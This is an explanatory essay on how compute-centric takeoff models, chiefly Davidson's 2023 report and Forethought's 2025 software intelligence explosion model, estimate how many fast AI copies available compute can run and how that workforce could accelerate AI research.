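# How compute-centric takeoff models treat running many fast AI copies

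## How computing power becomes a number of AI workers

Compute-centric takeoff models forecast how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, using computing power ("compute") as the main input. Training an AI model takes months, after which its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas training a person takes decades and produces one worker. If the copies can do research, especially AI research, then a stock of chips amounts to a workforce, and the forecaster has to work out how many AI workers the chips can run and how fast those workers think.

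The researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, models takeoff by deriving the number of AI copies from compute. One endpoint it uses for takeoff is the first year in which 10 billion human-level AIs could run. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden published another model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. This model assumes a starting workforce of 30 AI systems for each human researcher, with each system running at 30 times human speed, and derives only the workforce's growth.

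### What the chips do

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to create a model. Inference compute, which Davidson (2023) calls runtime compute, is the rate, in FLOP per second, at which the available chips can run the finished model. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test new algorithms. Davidson and Houlden treat it as a separate input from the labour of devising those algorithms, since a laboratory might have many AI researchers but few chips to test their ideas.

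A company that has finished training a model can often use the same chips to run copies of it, which is why forecasters expect the first capable model to provide a large workforce from the start. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the resources used for training could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

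Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm matches the old one's performance with a third of the FLOP, effective compute triples. Better algorithms can therefore increase the number of AI workers that the same hardware can run.

### The copy count

The basic formula is a division:

copies at human speed = inference compute ÷ FLOP per second that one copy needs

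A hypothetical company with 10²⁰ FLOP per second for inference, and a model that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to think at human speed, can run a million copies. If its engineers halve the computing power each copy needs, it can run two million, and if it then doubles its chips, four million. With the original chips and model, it could instead run 100,000 copies at ten times human speed or 10,000 at a hundred times, since in principle only the product of number and speed is fixed.

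The total computing power available is fairly easy to estimate, but the amount needed per AI worker is harder because nobody has yet built the AI that the formula is meant to count. One approach is to use estimates for the human brain. Davidson cites a standard median estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. An A100 chip delivered about a tenth of that for a dollar an hour, so an AI with the brain's requirements would cost about $10 an hour to run. Davidson also counts tasks as automated only if there is enough computing power to run the AI at scale. An AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks has not automated them if there is only enough inference compute to run one copy.

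### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

On real hardware, halving the number of copies doubles the speed of each over only part of the range. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights, the numbers set by training, from memory. One reading can serve many copies, so operators run copies in batches. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. Reading the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds however many copies share the rack. Up to about 870 copies, this reading takes up most of the time, and an extra copy slows the others very little. Under the idealised formula, a copy with the rack to itself would write about 1,150 tokens a second, only about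 50% more than the 770 that each of 870 copies would write. Beyond 870 copies, the calculations become the bottleneck, and doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each.

Longer inputs lower that crossover, to about 130 copies when the context grows from 8,000 tokens to 25,000. When Epoch AI fitted the formula to 111 real test runs, it also found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, caused by communication between chips and similar overheads. That delay limits a copy to 200 tokens a second unless it can produce several tokens per step, as some techniques allow.

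Extra chips increase the number of AI copies much more readily than their speed, so a forecast of many fast copies has to account for the hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI progress, projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. Most of that work would run on specialised inference chips.

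The dependence on memory also makes FLOP per second a poor measure of how many copies a chip can run. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison of chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

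### From workers to progress

A million researchers make less than a million times as much progress as one. The models use three ideas from the economics of growth to estimate the shortfall.

Research gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, an effect that economists call "fishing out". In symbols, g = R ÷ A^β, where g is the growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and β sets how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

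The parallelisation penalty, or "stepping on toes", is the research effort lost when many people work at once, because they duplicate or wait for one another's results. Research effort is R = N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers supply ten times the effort. More inference compute lets more copies of the same software run in parallel. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) likens this to expanding the pool of researchers, and a larger pool incurs the penalty.

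Running copies faster avoids the diminishing returns that come from adding more of them. A copy that thinks s times as fast as a human does s days' work in a day without adding anyone to coordinate with, so N copies supply R = s × N^λ units of research effort. At λ = 0.5, a million copies at human speed supply 1,000 units, while 10,000 copies at a hundred times human speed supply 10,000 units from what the basic formula counts as the same compute. This holds only if the research requires nothing but thinking and the hardware can run the copies that fast.

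The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. A common production function that uses it is Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), where Y is output, L is labour, K is some other input such as laboratory equipment or experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour. If σ is above 1, enough labour can overcome any shortage of K, but if σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output. With σ at 0.5, equal weights and equal starting amounts, even infinite labour would only double output. Davidson's growth model has a similar limit for the whole economy. He calculates that unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology were held fixed.

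### The simplest projection

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the simplest form of the copy-count formula, which needs only growth rates because they are interested in how fast the number of copies grows. They estimate that inference compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. For example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Multiplying the two rates gives an AI population that grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. They say AI effort is growing some 600 times faster, which is the ratio of AI's 2,400% annual growth to the human 4%.

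The calculation assumes that developers use every gain from training to run each copy with less compute, and every new inference chip to run more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard the result as an underestimate, because developers could choose smarter models instead, and a few brilliant researchers may be worth more than many ordinary ones. They also leave out improvements made after the main training run. An informal estimate from Anthropic puts these at another factor of three a year, which would raise the yearly growth factor from 25 to 75.

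The tenfold figure may overstate how quickly the FLOP needed per copy falls, because it measures prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the figure by arguing that doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the compute needed for inference, and that effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year (4.5-fold from physical compute, threefold from algorithms). But if developers scale a model and its training data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022, effective training compute must grow fourfold to halve the compute needed to run the model. Tenfold growth then reduces the compute needed per copy only about 3.2-fold, and the population of copies grows about eightfold a year.

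Newer measurements are mostly higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Multiplying the last two figures in the same way gives a workforce that grows about 43-fold a year, with the same doubt about prices.

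MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios depend on how long companies can keep scaling up and on whether a software feedback loop appears, in which AI improves the software that makes better AI. The scenarios do not assume that present rates will last. "Parity" is the point at which AI research effort matches that of all human researchers.

| Growth per year | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Inference compute | AI research effort |
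|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 4.5× | 3× | 2.5× | at least 25× |
| Coming decade, no feedback loop | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× | at least 12× |
| Coming decade, feedback loop | 2.5× | 8× | 2.5× | at least 50× |
| Decade after parity, conservative | none | 2.5× | 2× | 5× |
| Decade after parity, aggressive | 2× | 5× | 2.5× | 25× |

Even the growth rate in the lowest row is far higher than that of the human research workforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, compared with roughly ten million working human researchers. The AI researchers would match that number in about a year and a half if they grew 25-fold a year, and in about three years if they grew fivefold, so it matters rather little here whether the true rate is 8 or 43.

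MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take at least a 600-fold rise in total research effort over that decade. Their model accounts for ideas getting harder to find ("fishing out") and researchers duplicating each other's work ("stepping on toes"). In their conservative scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold. To allow for delays from experiments and equipment, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. That factor of ten is an assumption. If labour is a poor substitute for equipment, a shortage of equipment would cap research output no matter how much labour was added.

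### How many copies present chips could run

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated the number of AI workers a single company could run. They estimated that OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used 44% of it for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. They combined this calculation with a separate estimate based on ChatGPT's traffic and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

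Converting tokens into workers is the harder step. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which would give between 2.4 and 24 million. Denain and colleagues combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same compute by the brain's supposed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gives only about 100,000 workers, roughly a seventieth of the median. The choice of conversion method can therefore change the estimate more than several years of chip-building would.

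The token counts also affect estimates of thinking speed. A model that needs 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work, and writes 200 tokens a second, finishes in 8 to 83 minutes. It produces tokens about 24 times faster than a person, but it may complete the task anywhere from seven times faster to a little slower.

The OpenAI figure dates from October 2025 and is by now surely too low for the company's hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's appeared to be growing even faster. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives a newer estimate for the whole world. It starts with projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, converts these into a number of chips, and multiplies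 by the number of agents each chip can run at once. This gives 30 to 170 million agents on the most capable models, in Stewart's summary, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because agents can work nights and weekends, those on the most capable models would work as many hours a week as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The estimate assumes that all the hardware comes online and runs agents without pause, and it doesn't account for how fast or how well they work.

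Takeoff models need only a small part of such a workforce. Denain and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people, which equals one in 700 of OpenAI's 7 million digital workers. But those digital workers could not do the whole job. In October 2026 Stewart reported on InnovationEval, a new Epoch AI benchmark that tests whether the best models can automate AI research and development, and summarized the answer as "not yet".

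## Davidson's 2023 model and its trillions of AI copies

Davidson (2023) built the Full Takeoff Model to forecast when AGI will arrive and how long takeoff will last. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* defines AGI as AI that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100%. Automating the first 20% would add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP.

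Epoch AI wrote the model's code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where anyone can change its settings.

### How the model runs

The simulation advances in small time steps, each starting from the largest AI training run. The run's effective compute is the money spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys and the efficiency of the software, and this determines which tasks AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks after a run of 10³² FLOP and all of them after a run of 10³⁶, measured in the FLOP that 2020 algorithms would need. The largest run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

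Davidson calls the distance from 10³² to 10³⁶ the effective FLOP gap. It is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. He guesses that two improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and IQ in people suggests about two. But AI beats people at some tasks long before it can do others, so the range of difficulty across all paid work is probably wider than a comparison of human brains suggests.

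The model next calculates whether the available compute could run enough AI copies to replace the people who do the tasks AI can perform. The compute is nearly always sufficient. The full *Takeoff speeds report* assumes 1.6 million software researchers in 2022, which Davidson admits is 10 to 100 times too many. The error hardly matters, because training compute is almost always the constraint on automation.

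Automated research then improves software and hardware. In a simplified version of the model, the input to software research is L^(1−f) × C^f, where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. As f rises from zero to one, the weight shifts entirely from humans to AIs. Davidson expects human input to grow at about 25% a year and effective compute at about 100%, so once f reaches a quarter, AI adds as much growth as people would without automation. The full model uses a stricter formula, in which the tasks AI cannot do limit the gains from automating the others, and it treats compute for experiments as a separate input. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives similar formulas for hardware research and for the production of goods and services. Better software, better chips and a richer economy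 allow a larger training run in the next step, which automates more tasks.

Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's value once it could automate about 6% of tasks, and growth then speeds up. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples every year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on these chips doubles about every three years.

### What each copy contributes

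After the wake-up, the share of the world's compute that runs AIs doing software research rises quickly to a cap. Davidson puts the cap at about 20% in his summary for Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and at about 10% in the full report. The parallelisation penalty applies to AI researchers as it does to human ones, but Davidson gives the AIs a 60-fold advantage in research productivity, which he gets by multiplying factors of ten for faster thinking, three for working around the clock and two for better motivation. He leaves out a factor of 100 for the difference between average and top workers, since most researchers are already near the top.

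The factor of ten is based on AI running a thousand times faster than a human, which two people Davidson consulted thought was possible. That speed multiplies research effort by 1,000, but the same chips can then run only a thousandth as many copies. With the parallelisation penalty at λ = 2/3, roughly Davidson's best guess, having fewer copies divides research effort by 100, so the net gain is tenfold.

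Current hardware is far from that speed. A copy that writes 200 tokens a second has a 24-fold speed, for which the same calculation gives a gain of just under three. The total advantage would then be about 17 instead of 60.

### Ten trillion copies

Davidson estimates in the Open Philanthropy summary that about 10 trillion AGIs could run by the time the first one has been trained. His main inputs are 10³⁶ FLOP to train an AGI and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run one. The number follows from the copy-count formula if training takes 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. That training time is only an illustration:

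10³⁶ FLOP ÷ 10⁷ seconds = 10²⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁹ FLOP per second ÷ 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for each copy = 10¹³ copies

If developers did the same training run in half the time, they would need twice as many chips, which could then run twice as many copies. Better software does not change the number of copies as long as it reduces the compute needed for training and for running each copy by the same factor.

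A comment on the LessWrong post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes the same comparison without using a training time. On the model's default settings, training an AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one for a working year of 250 eight-hour days. The compute for one training run would therefore be enough to run AGIs for roughly 10 trillion working years.

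The compute needed to run each copy is uncertain. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* starts with 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and divides it by six to account for the AIs' longer hours and better motivation, which gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. Without that adjustment, there would be one trillion copies.

The training requirement matters far more, because the number of copies is proportional to it if the running cost stays the same:

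| FLOP needed to train AGI | FLOP per second during a run of 10⁷ seconds | Copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10²⁹ | 10 trillion |
| 10³¹ | 10²⁴ | 100 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10²¹ | 100,000 |

The trillions of copies depend on AGI needing a great deal of compute to train and comparatively little to run. This could happen if AI has to practise long tasks. Training on month-long projects could take about 100,000 times as much compute as training on ten-second tasks, but the finished model would need no more compute to run.

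If there were 100,000 copies and a fifth of the compute went to software research, there would be 20,000 AI researchers, only about twice the staff of today's leading AI companies. Davidson therefore forecasts very fast progress after AGI unless training it takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP, in which case there might be too few copies to speed up research much.

However, a model may take little compute to train because it is small, and a small model also takes little compute to run. If developers scale a model and its data together, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a training run that uses 10⁸ times less compute produces a model 10⁴ times smaller. The division then gives a billion copies instead of 100,000. Low training requirements are a serious problem for the forecast only if the model still takes a lot of compute to run.

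### Using spare copies to shorten training

Abundant compute for running AI can also make up for a training run that is too small. Models often do better when they think for longer, for instance by producing many answers and picking the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on maths problems, in which generating 100 solutions and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

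In Davidson's example, developers stop training at 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI requires. They use the compute that could run 100 billion AGIs to run this weaker model instead. It needs 100 times more running compute to do the same work, so they get the equivalent of one billion AGIs, still far more than the tens of thousands of people who work on software for leading AI systems. Davidson thinks that substituting running compute for training compute in this way could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including this in the model makes his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

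Using more runtime compute to make up for a smaller training run quickly reduces the number of AGI-equivalents if developers have only the chips they trained on. A training run ten times smaller leaves a tenth of the chips, and each unit of work takes ten times as much compute, so output falls a hundredfold. Starting from 10 trillion copies, cutting training by three orders of magnitude leaves the equivalent of 10 million AGIs, and cutting it by five leaves 1,000. If AGI required only 10²⁸ FLOP to train, a training run 100 times smaller than that would leave the equivalent of ten AGIs.

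A reviewer of the draft objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that Davidson had switched the exchange off in the model. The results were very sensitive to it, and the reviewer thought developers would almost certainly make the exchange in practice. Davidson had written that experiments supported an exchange of at least a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to allow it almost indefinitely. The reviewer did not think the experiments and the theory conflicted, and had shared an analysis of one theoretical model in which the exchange stops at about three orders of magnitude.

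Davidson's published range of one to three orders of magnitude stays within the reviewer's limit, except for the words "possibly more". He lists the exchange among the reasons his median date for AGI, 2043, is ten years earlier than the one in Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast. He took his training requirements from that forecast.

### What the model forecasts

With a gap of four orders of magnitude and growth of half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff would last eight years. Modeling human investment more fully lengthens this to about 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution to research and the economy shortens it to about five. Davidson then varied the inputs across 10,000 simulations. The median fell to about three years, partly because the simulations had smaller gaps on average and partly because some made AI research easier to automate than other work.

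| Years from 20% to 100% automation | Main simulations | Simulations with lower training requirements | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Median | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

The simulations with lower requirements centre on 10³¹ FLOP. Davidson allows for delays that the model leaves out, and for a sudden jump in ability that would make takeoff very short. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 3.6 years for takeoff and 2045 for AGI, which differ somewhat from the report's.

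Davidson expects less than a year to pass between AGI and superintelligence, which he defines as AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a rough calculation. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work by the time of AGI, because the easier ideas will be gone. But if AGI takes 10³² FLOP to train, a tenth of that compute could run 100 million AI researchers. Simple division suggests they would do the required four million researcher-years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson gives about a month. The calculation leaves out the parallelisation penalty and any wait for experiments.

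Whether later doublings come faster or slower depends on the returns to research. Suppose 1,000 AGIs take a year to do as much software research as everyone had done before. If that research more than doubles software efficiency, the same chips can run more than 2,000 AGIs. Doubling the total amount of research again takes twice as much work, but more than twice as many AGIs are now doing it, so it takes less than a year. Davidson calls the result a "software-only singularity" and gives it a probability of about 65%. It would be temporary, because returns fall as software approaches its physical limits.

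Davidson's central estimate is that doubling cumulative research doubles software 1.25 times, not far above the threshold of one. He got this by halving the estimate of 2.5 for image-recognition software, because researchers get quicker feedback in image recognition than they would on AGI. The range in his simulations, 0.8 to 5, includes values at which progress would slow down. The draft reviewer added that progress can keep accelerating in this way only if the delay between improving software and using it shrinks towards zero.

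### How the code ties easy tasks to hard ones

A user of the model chooses the training compute required for 100% automation and the gap between 20% and 100%. The code divides that gap, in orders of magnitude, into seven equal units and places the threshold for 5% automation two and a half units below the threshold for 20%. Widening the gap therefore also moves the 5% threshold further below the 20% threshold, which few readers would guess from the settings.

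Suppose someone raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but keeps the 20% threshold at 10³². The gap between the two grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and the threshold for 5% automation falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹. This change alone cuts the compute needed to automate easy tasks by a factor of about 12, and investors recognize AI's potential about two and a half years earlier. If the lower thresholds instead stay fixed relative to the 20% threshold, the earlier milestones don't move, and takeoff lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6.

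The code's assumption is reasonable if the same causes spread out task difficulty above and below the 20% threshold, because wide variation above it would then probably mean wide variation below it. But someone might raise the requirement for full automation because the last tasks need a kind of training that uses a lot of compute, which is no reason to expect the first tasks to get easier. The assumption also affects one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a fixed AGI training requirement, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. A wider gap does let weaker AI start helping with research earlier, but the code overstates how early because it also lowers the requirements for the easiest tasks.

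### The 2023 inputs against later evidence

Davidson assumed that software doubles in efficiency every 2.5 years, which now looks too slow. More recent estimates of algorithmic progress, three to 3.5-fold a year, imply a doubling every seven or eight months. Davidson deliberately chose a rate about half as fast as the one researchers had measured on image recognition. Halving the rate implied by threefold annual progress gives a doubling about every 15 months, still twice as fast as he assumed. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI two to five years closer and shorten takeoff.

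The requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is harder to test, because nobody has trained an AGI, but the model's prediction for automation today can be checked. If physical training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year since mid-2022 and algorithms have improved threefold a year, the largest training run now amounts to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in Davidson's units. On his best-guess settings, AI performs no new tasks below 10³⁰ FLOP. Yet AI already completes software tasks that take a person an hour, so either the AGI requirement is too high or the easiest tasks need a smaller fraction of it than the code allows.

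Improvements made after the main training run could also explain the mismatch. Anthropic informally estimates that these add another factor of three a year, which would raise today's figure to about 3 × 10³¹. In the model, AI would then perform between 10% and 20% of cognitive tasks. At these growth rates, training runs would reach 10³⁶ in late 2032, or in late 2029 with the later improvements included, though physical compute may not keep growing so fast. Davidson's best guess for full automation was 2044.

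Multiplying compute by software efficiency may underestimate progress. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cited measurements in which transformers, the design behind current language models, gained a larger advantage over an older design as compute increased. If that trend held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the advantage would grow about 150-fold, and a multiplier that doesn't vary with compute would leave out this growth.

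If the training requirement is much lower than 10³⁶ FLOP, AGI will arrive sooner, but fewer copies will be able to run at that point. With a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP and the same compute to run each copy, the number would be 100 million, which is within Li and Bye's range for the number of agents that chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run.

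## Forethought's 2025 model of AI research after full automation

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought begins when an AI company has fully automated its research. They call the AI that makes this possible ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". They define ASARA by the workforce they chose for the model's start, which has 30 equally capable copies running at 30 times human speed for each researcher, or 900 times as much research labour.

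Full automation could mean anything from ten times as much labour to 100,000 times. With a low figure, the forecast would begin with several years of slow acceleration, when growth in computing power would matter a great deal, and the model leaves that growth out. With a high figure, much of the rapid software improvement the model is meant to forecast would already have happened. Davidson and Houlden chose a definition between the two.

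The copy-count formula can produce a similar number. Suppose a company trains ASARA with 10²⁸ FLOP on chips that deliver 10²¹ FLOP per second, then runs it on the same chips. If matching one person takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chips can do the work of a million people, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 researchers. But Davidson and Houlden chose the 10¹⁵ figure because it fits their definition, so the calculation shows only that such a workforce is possible.

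Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the size of the AI workforce from compute. They expect that a company able to train ASARA could run millions of copies. However, they add that the first copies might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

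### How AI labour feeds back into software

After ASARA arrives, the model holds the company's compute constant. Only software improves, which here means every source of AI progress other than more compute, including algorithms, data and post-training methods. Three equations describe the feedback loop:

Ṡ = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of software and Ṡ is how fast it rises. R is research input, which combines cognitive labour L with experiment compute C. As before, λ is the parallelisation penalty and β sets how quickly research gets harder. α is the weight on labour, and a, b, c and d are constants that set the starting rates. The second equation gives labour and experiment compute an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute.

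The third equation closes the loop. If software becomes twice as good, the same chips supply twice as much research labour. This multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^(λα), while the greater difficulty of further improvements divides it by 2^β. The time needed for each doubling of software therefore follows a simple rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)

Davidson and Houlden rewrite the rule using two quantities that are easier to estimate. One is p = λα, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. The other is r_cog = λα ÷ β, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative cognitive research doubles. The rule becomes:

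next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r_cog − 1))

If r_cog is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forethought's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give p = 0.3 and r_cog = 1.2. With these values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last.

A low p makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. Eth and Davidson use a simpler calculation that in effect sets p to 1. With r_cog at 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 9% longer when p is 0.3.

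### What 900 times as much labour is worth

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much ASARA speeds up research on its first day by treating extra copies and extra speed separately. Thirty times as many copies multiply the pace of software progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Thirty times the speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking avoids the parallelisation penalty. Together they make progress 15 times faster.

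The same 900-fold increase in labour would have a different effect if the company divided it differently:

| Workforce replacing each researcher | Gain from copies | Gain from speed | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 7.7× | none | 7.7× |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 2.8× | 5.5× | 15× |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | none | 30× | 30× |

A forecaster who knows only the total amount of AI labour could therefore be wrong about the speed-up by a factor of four. Thirty times human speed is close to what current hardware allows. If a person thinks at about eight tokens a second, thirty times that speed is about 250 tokens a second, somewhat above the limit of 200 in Epoch AI's tests.

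Once the simulation starts, the model no longer distinguishes copies from speed. In the law of motion, λ applies to the whole research input, so faster thinking is penalised as much as extra copies, and 900 times as much labour gives a speed-up of 7.7 however the company divides it between copies and speed. Davidson and Houlden don't use either result directly. They choose a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, after considering surveys of researchers and other evidence. They set it low partly because weaker AI will already have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

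### Counting better researchers as more researchers

ASARA's successors will probably be faster and more capable as well as more numerous, but the model has only one number for software, so Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent increase in copies. The software number doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies, or when AI becomes faster or more capable in a way that speeds up research as much as doubling the copies would. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, for example, doubling every copy's thinking speed has the same effect on research as running 3.2 times as many copies.

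Improvements in capability are harder to convert into extra copies. If researchers double training efficiency, they can train a better model with the same compute, and Davidson and Houlden estimate how many extra copies that improvement is worth. They cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest one doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5, and they settle on 2.

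These studies compare people or AI systems that differ modestly in ability. The model extends the result to AI researchers far better than any human, although no number of average physicists working for a month could have replaced Einstein. Davidson accepts that adding copies would eventually stop helping, but he expects most of the additional "copies" to represent greater ability. He assumes that each further step in ability will speed up research as much as the last. The model overestimates progress if returns to ability diminish, and underestimates it if superhuman researchers find ideas that people could never have found.

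Davidson also checked the conversion by combining a survey of AI researchers with a separate estimate of how compute affects ability. This suggested that ten times as much effective training compute makes research only 2.2 times faster, whereas his median values imply about four times. He concluded that he might have given capability too much weight.

### Whether progress speeds up or slows down

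The best data on r_cog come from image recognition. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2022, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubled training efficiency about 1.4 times. Eth and Davidson report a range of 0.8 to 2.4 around that estimate, so even the historical figure could be below 1. Davidson and Houlden then adjust it five times:

| r_cog after each step | Reason for the adjustment |
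|---|---|
| 1.4 | Starting estimate from image recognition |
| 2.8 | More efficient training also makes AI more capable, which doubles the estimate |
| 4 | Fine-tuning, prompting and other methods improve AI after its main training run |
| 3 | Experiment compute has been growing, but the model holds it constant |
| 1.7 | Researchers can no longer find easy improvements by moving to larger hardware |
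| 1.2 | Returns will probably fall before ASARA arrives |

The reduction from 3 to 1.7 comes from two measurements of training efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden think OpenAI's method better matches a world with fixed hardware, so they multiply 3 by 9/16.

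For the last step, Forethought assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that returns fall steadily to zero as it approaches them. Each order of magnitude of progress therefore lowers r_cog by 0.17. At one order of magnitude every two years, software would advance by three orders of magnitude before 2030, lowering r_cog by about 0.5. If ASARA arrives after less software progress than that, r_cog will be higher.

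The final estimate is close to the initial one, but whether it exceeds 1 depends on converting capability into copies. Without the doubling in the second row, the final estimate would be 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

Davidson and Houlden test this by estimating r_cog from efficiency alone. They lower 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency does not always reduce the compute needed to run a model by as much. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as compressing a trained model, and regard the result as broadly consistent with 1.2. However, the check leaves out the three downward adjustments in the main estimate. Applying those would give about 0.3 to 0.6, so the check offers little support for the claim that progress would accelerate without gains in capability.

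In the simulations, r_cog ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it has about a 58% chance of starting above 1. Eth and Davidson had earlier guessed 0.5 to 2 with hardware held constant, and put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues put it at about 50%.

### A year after ASARA

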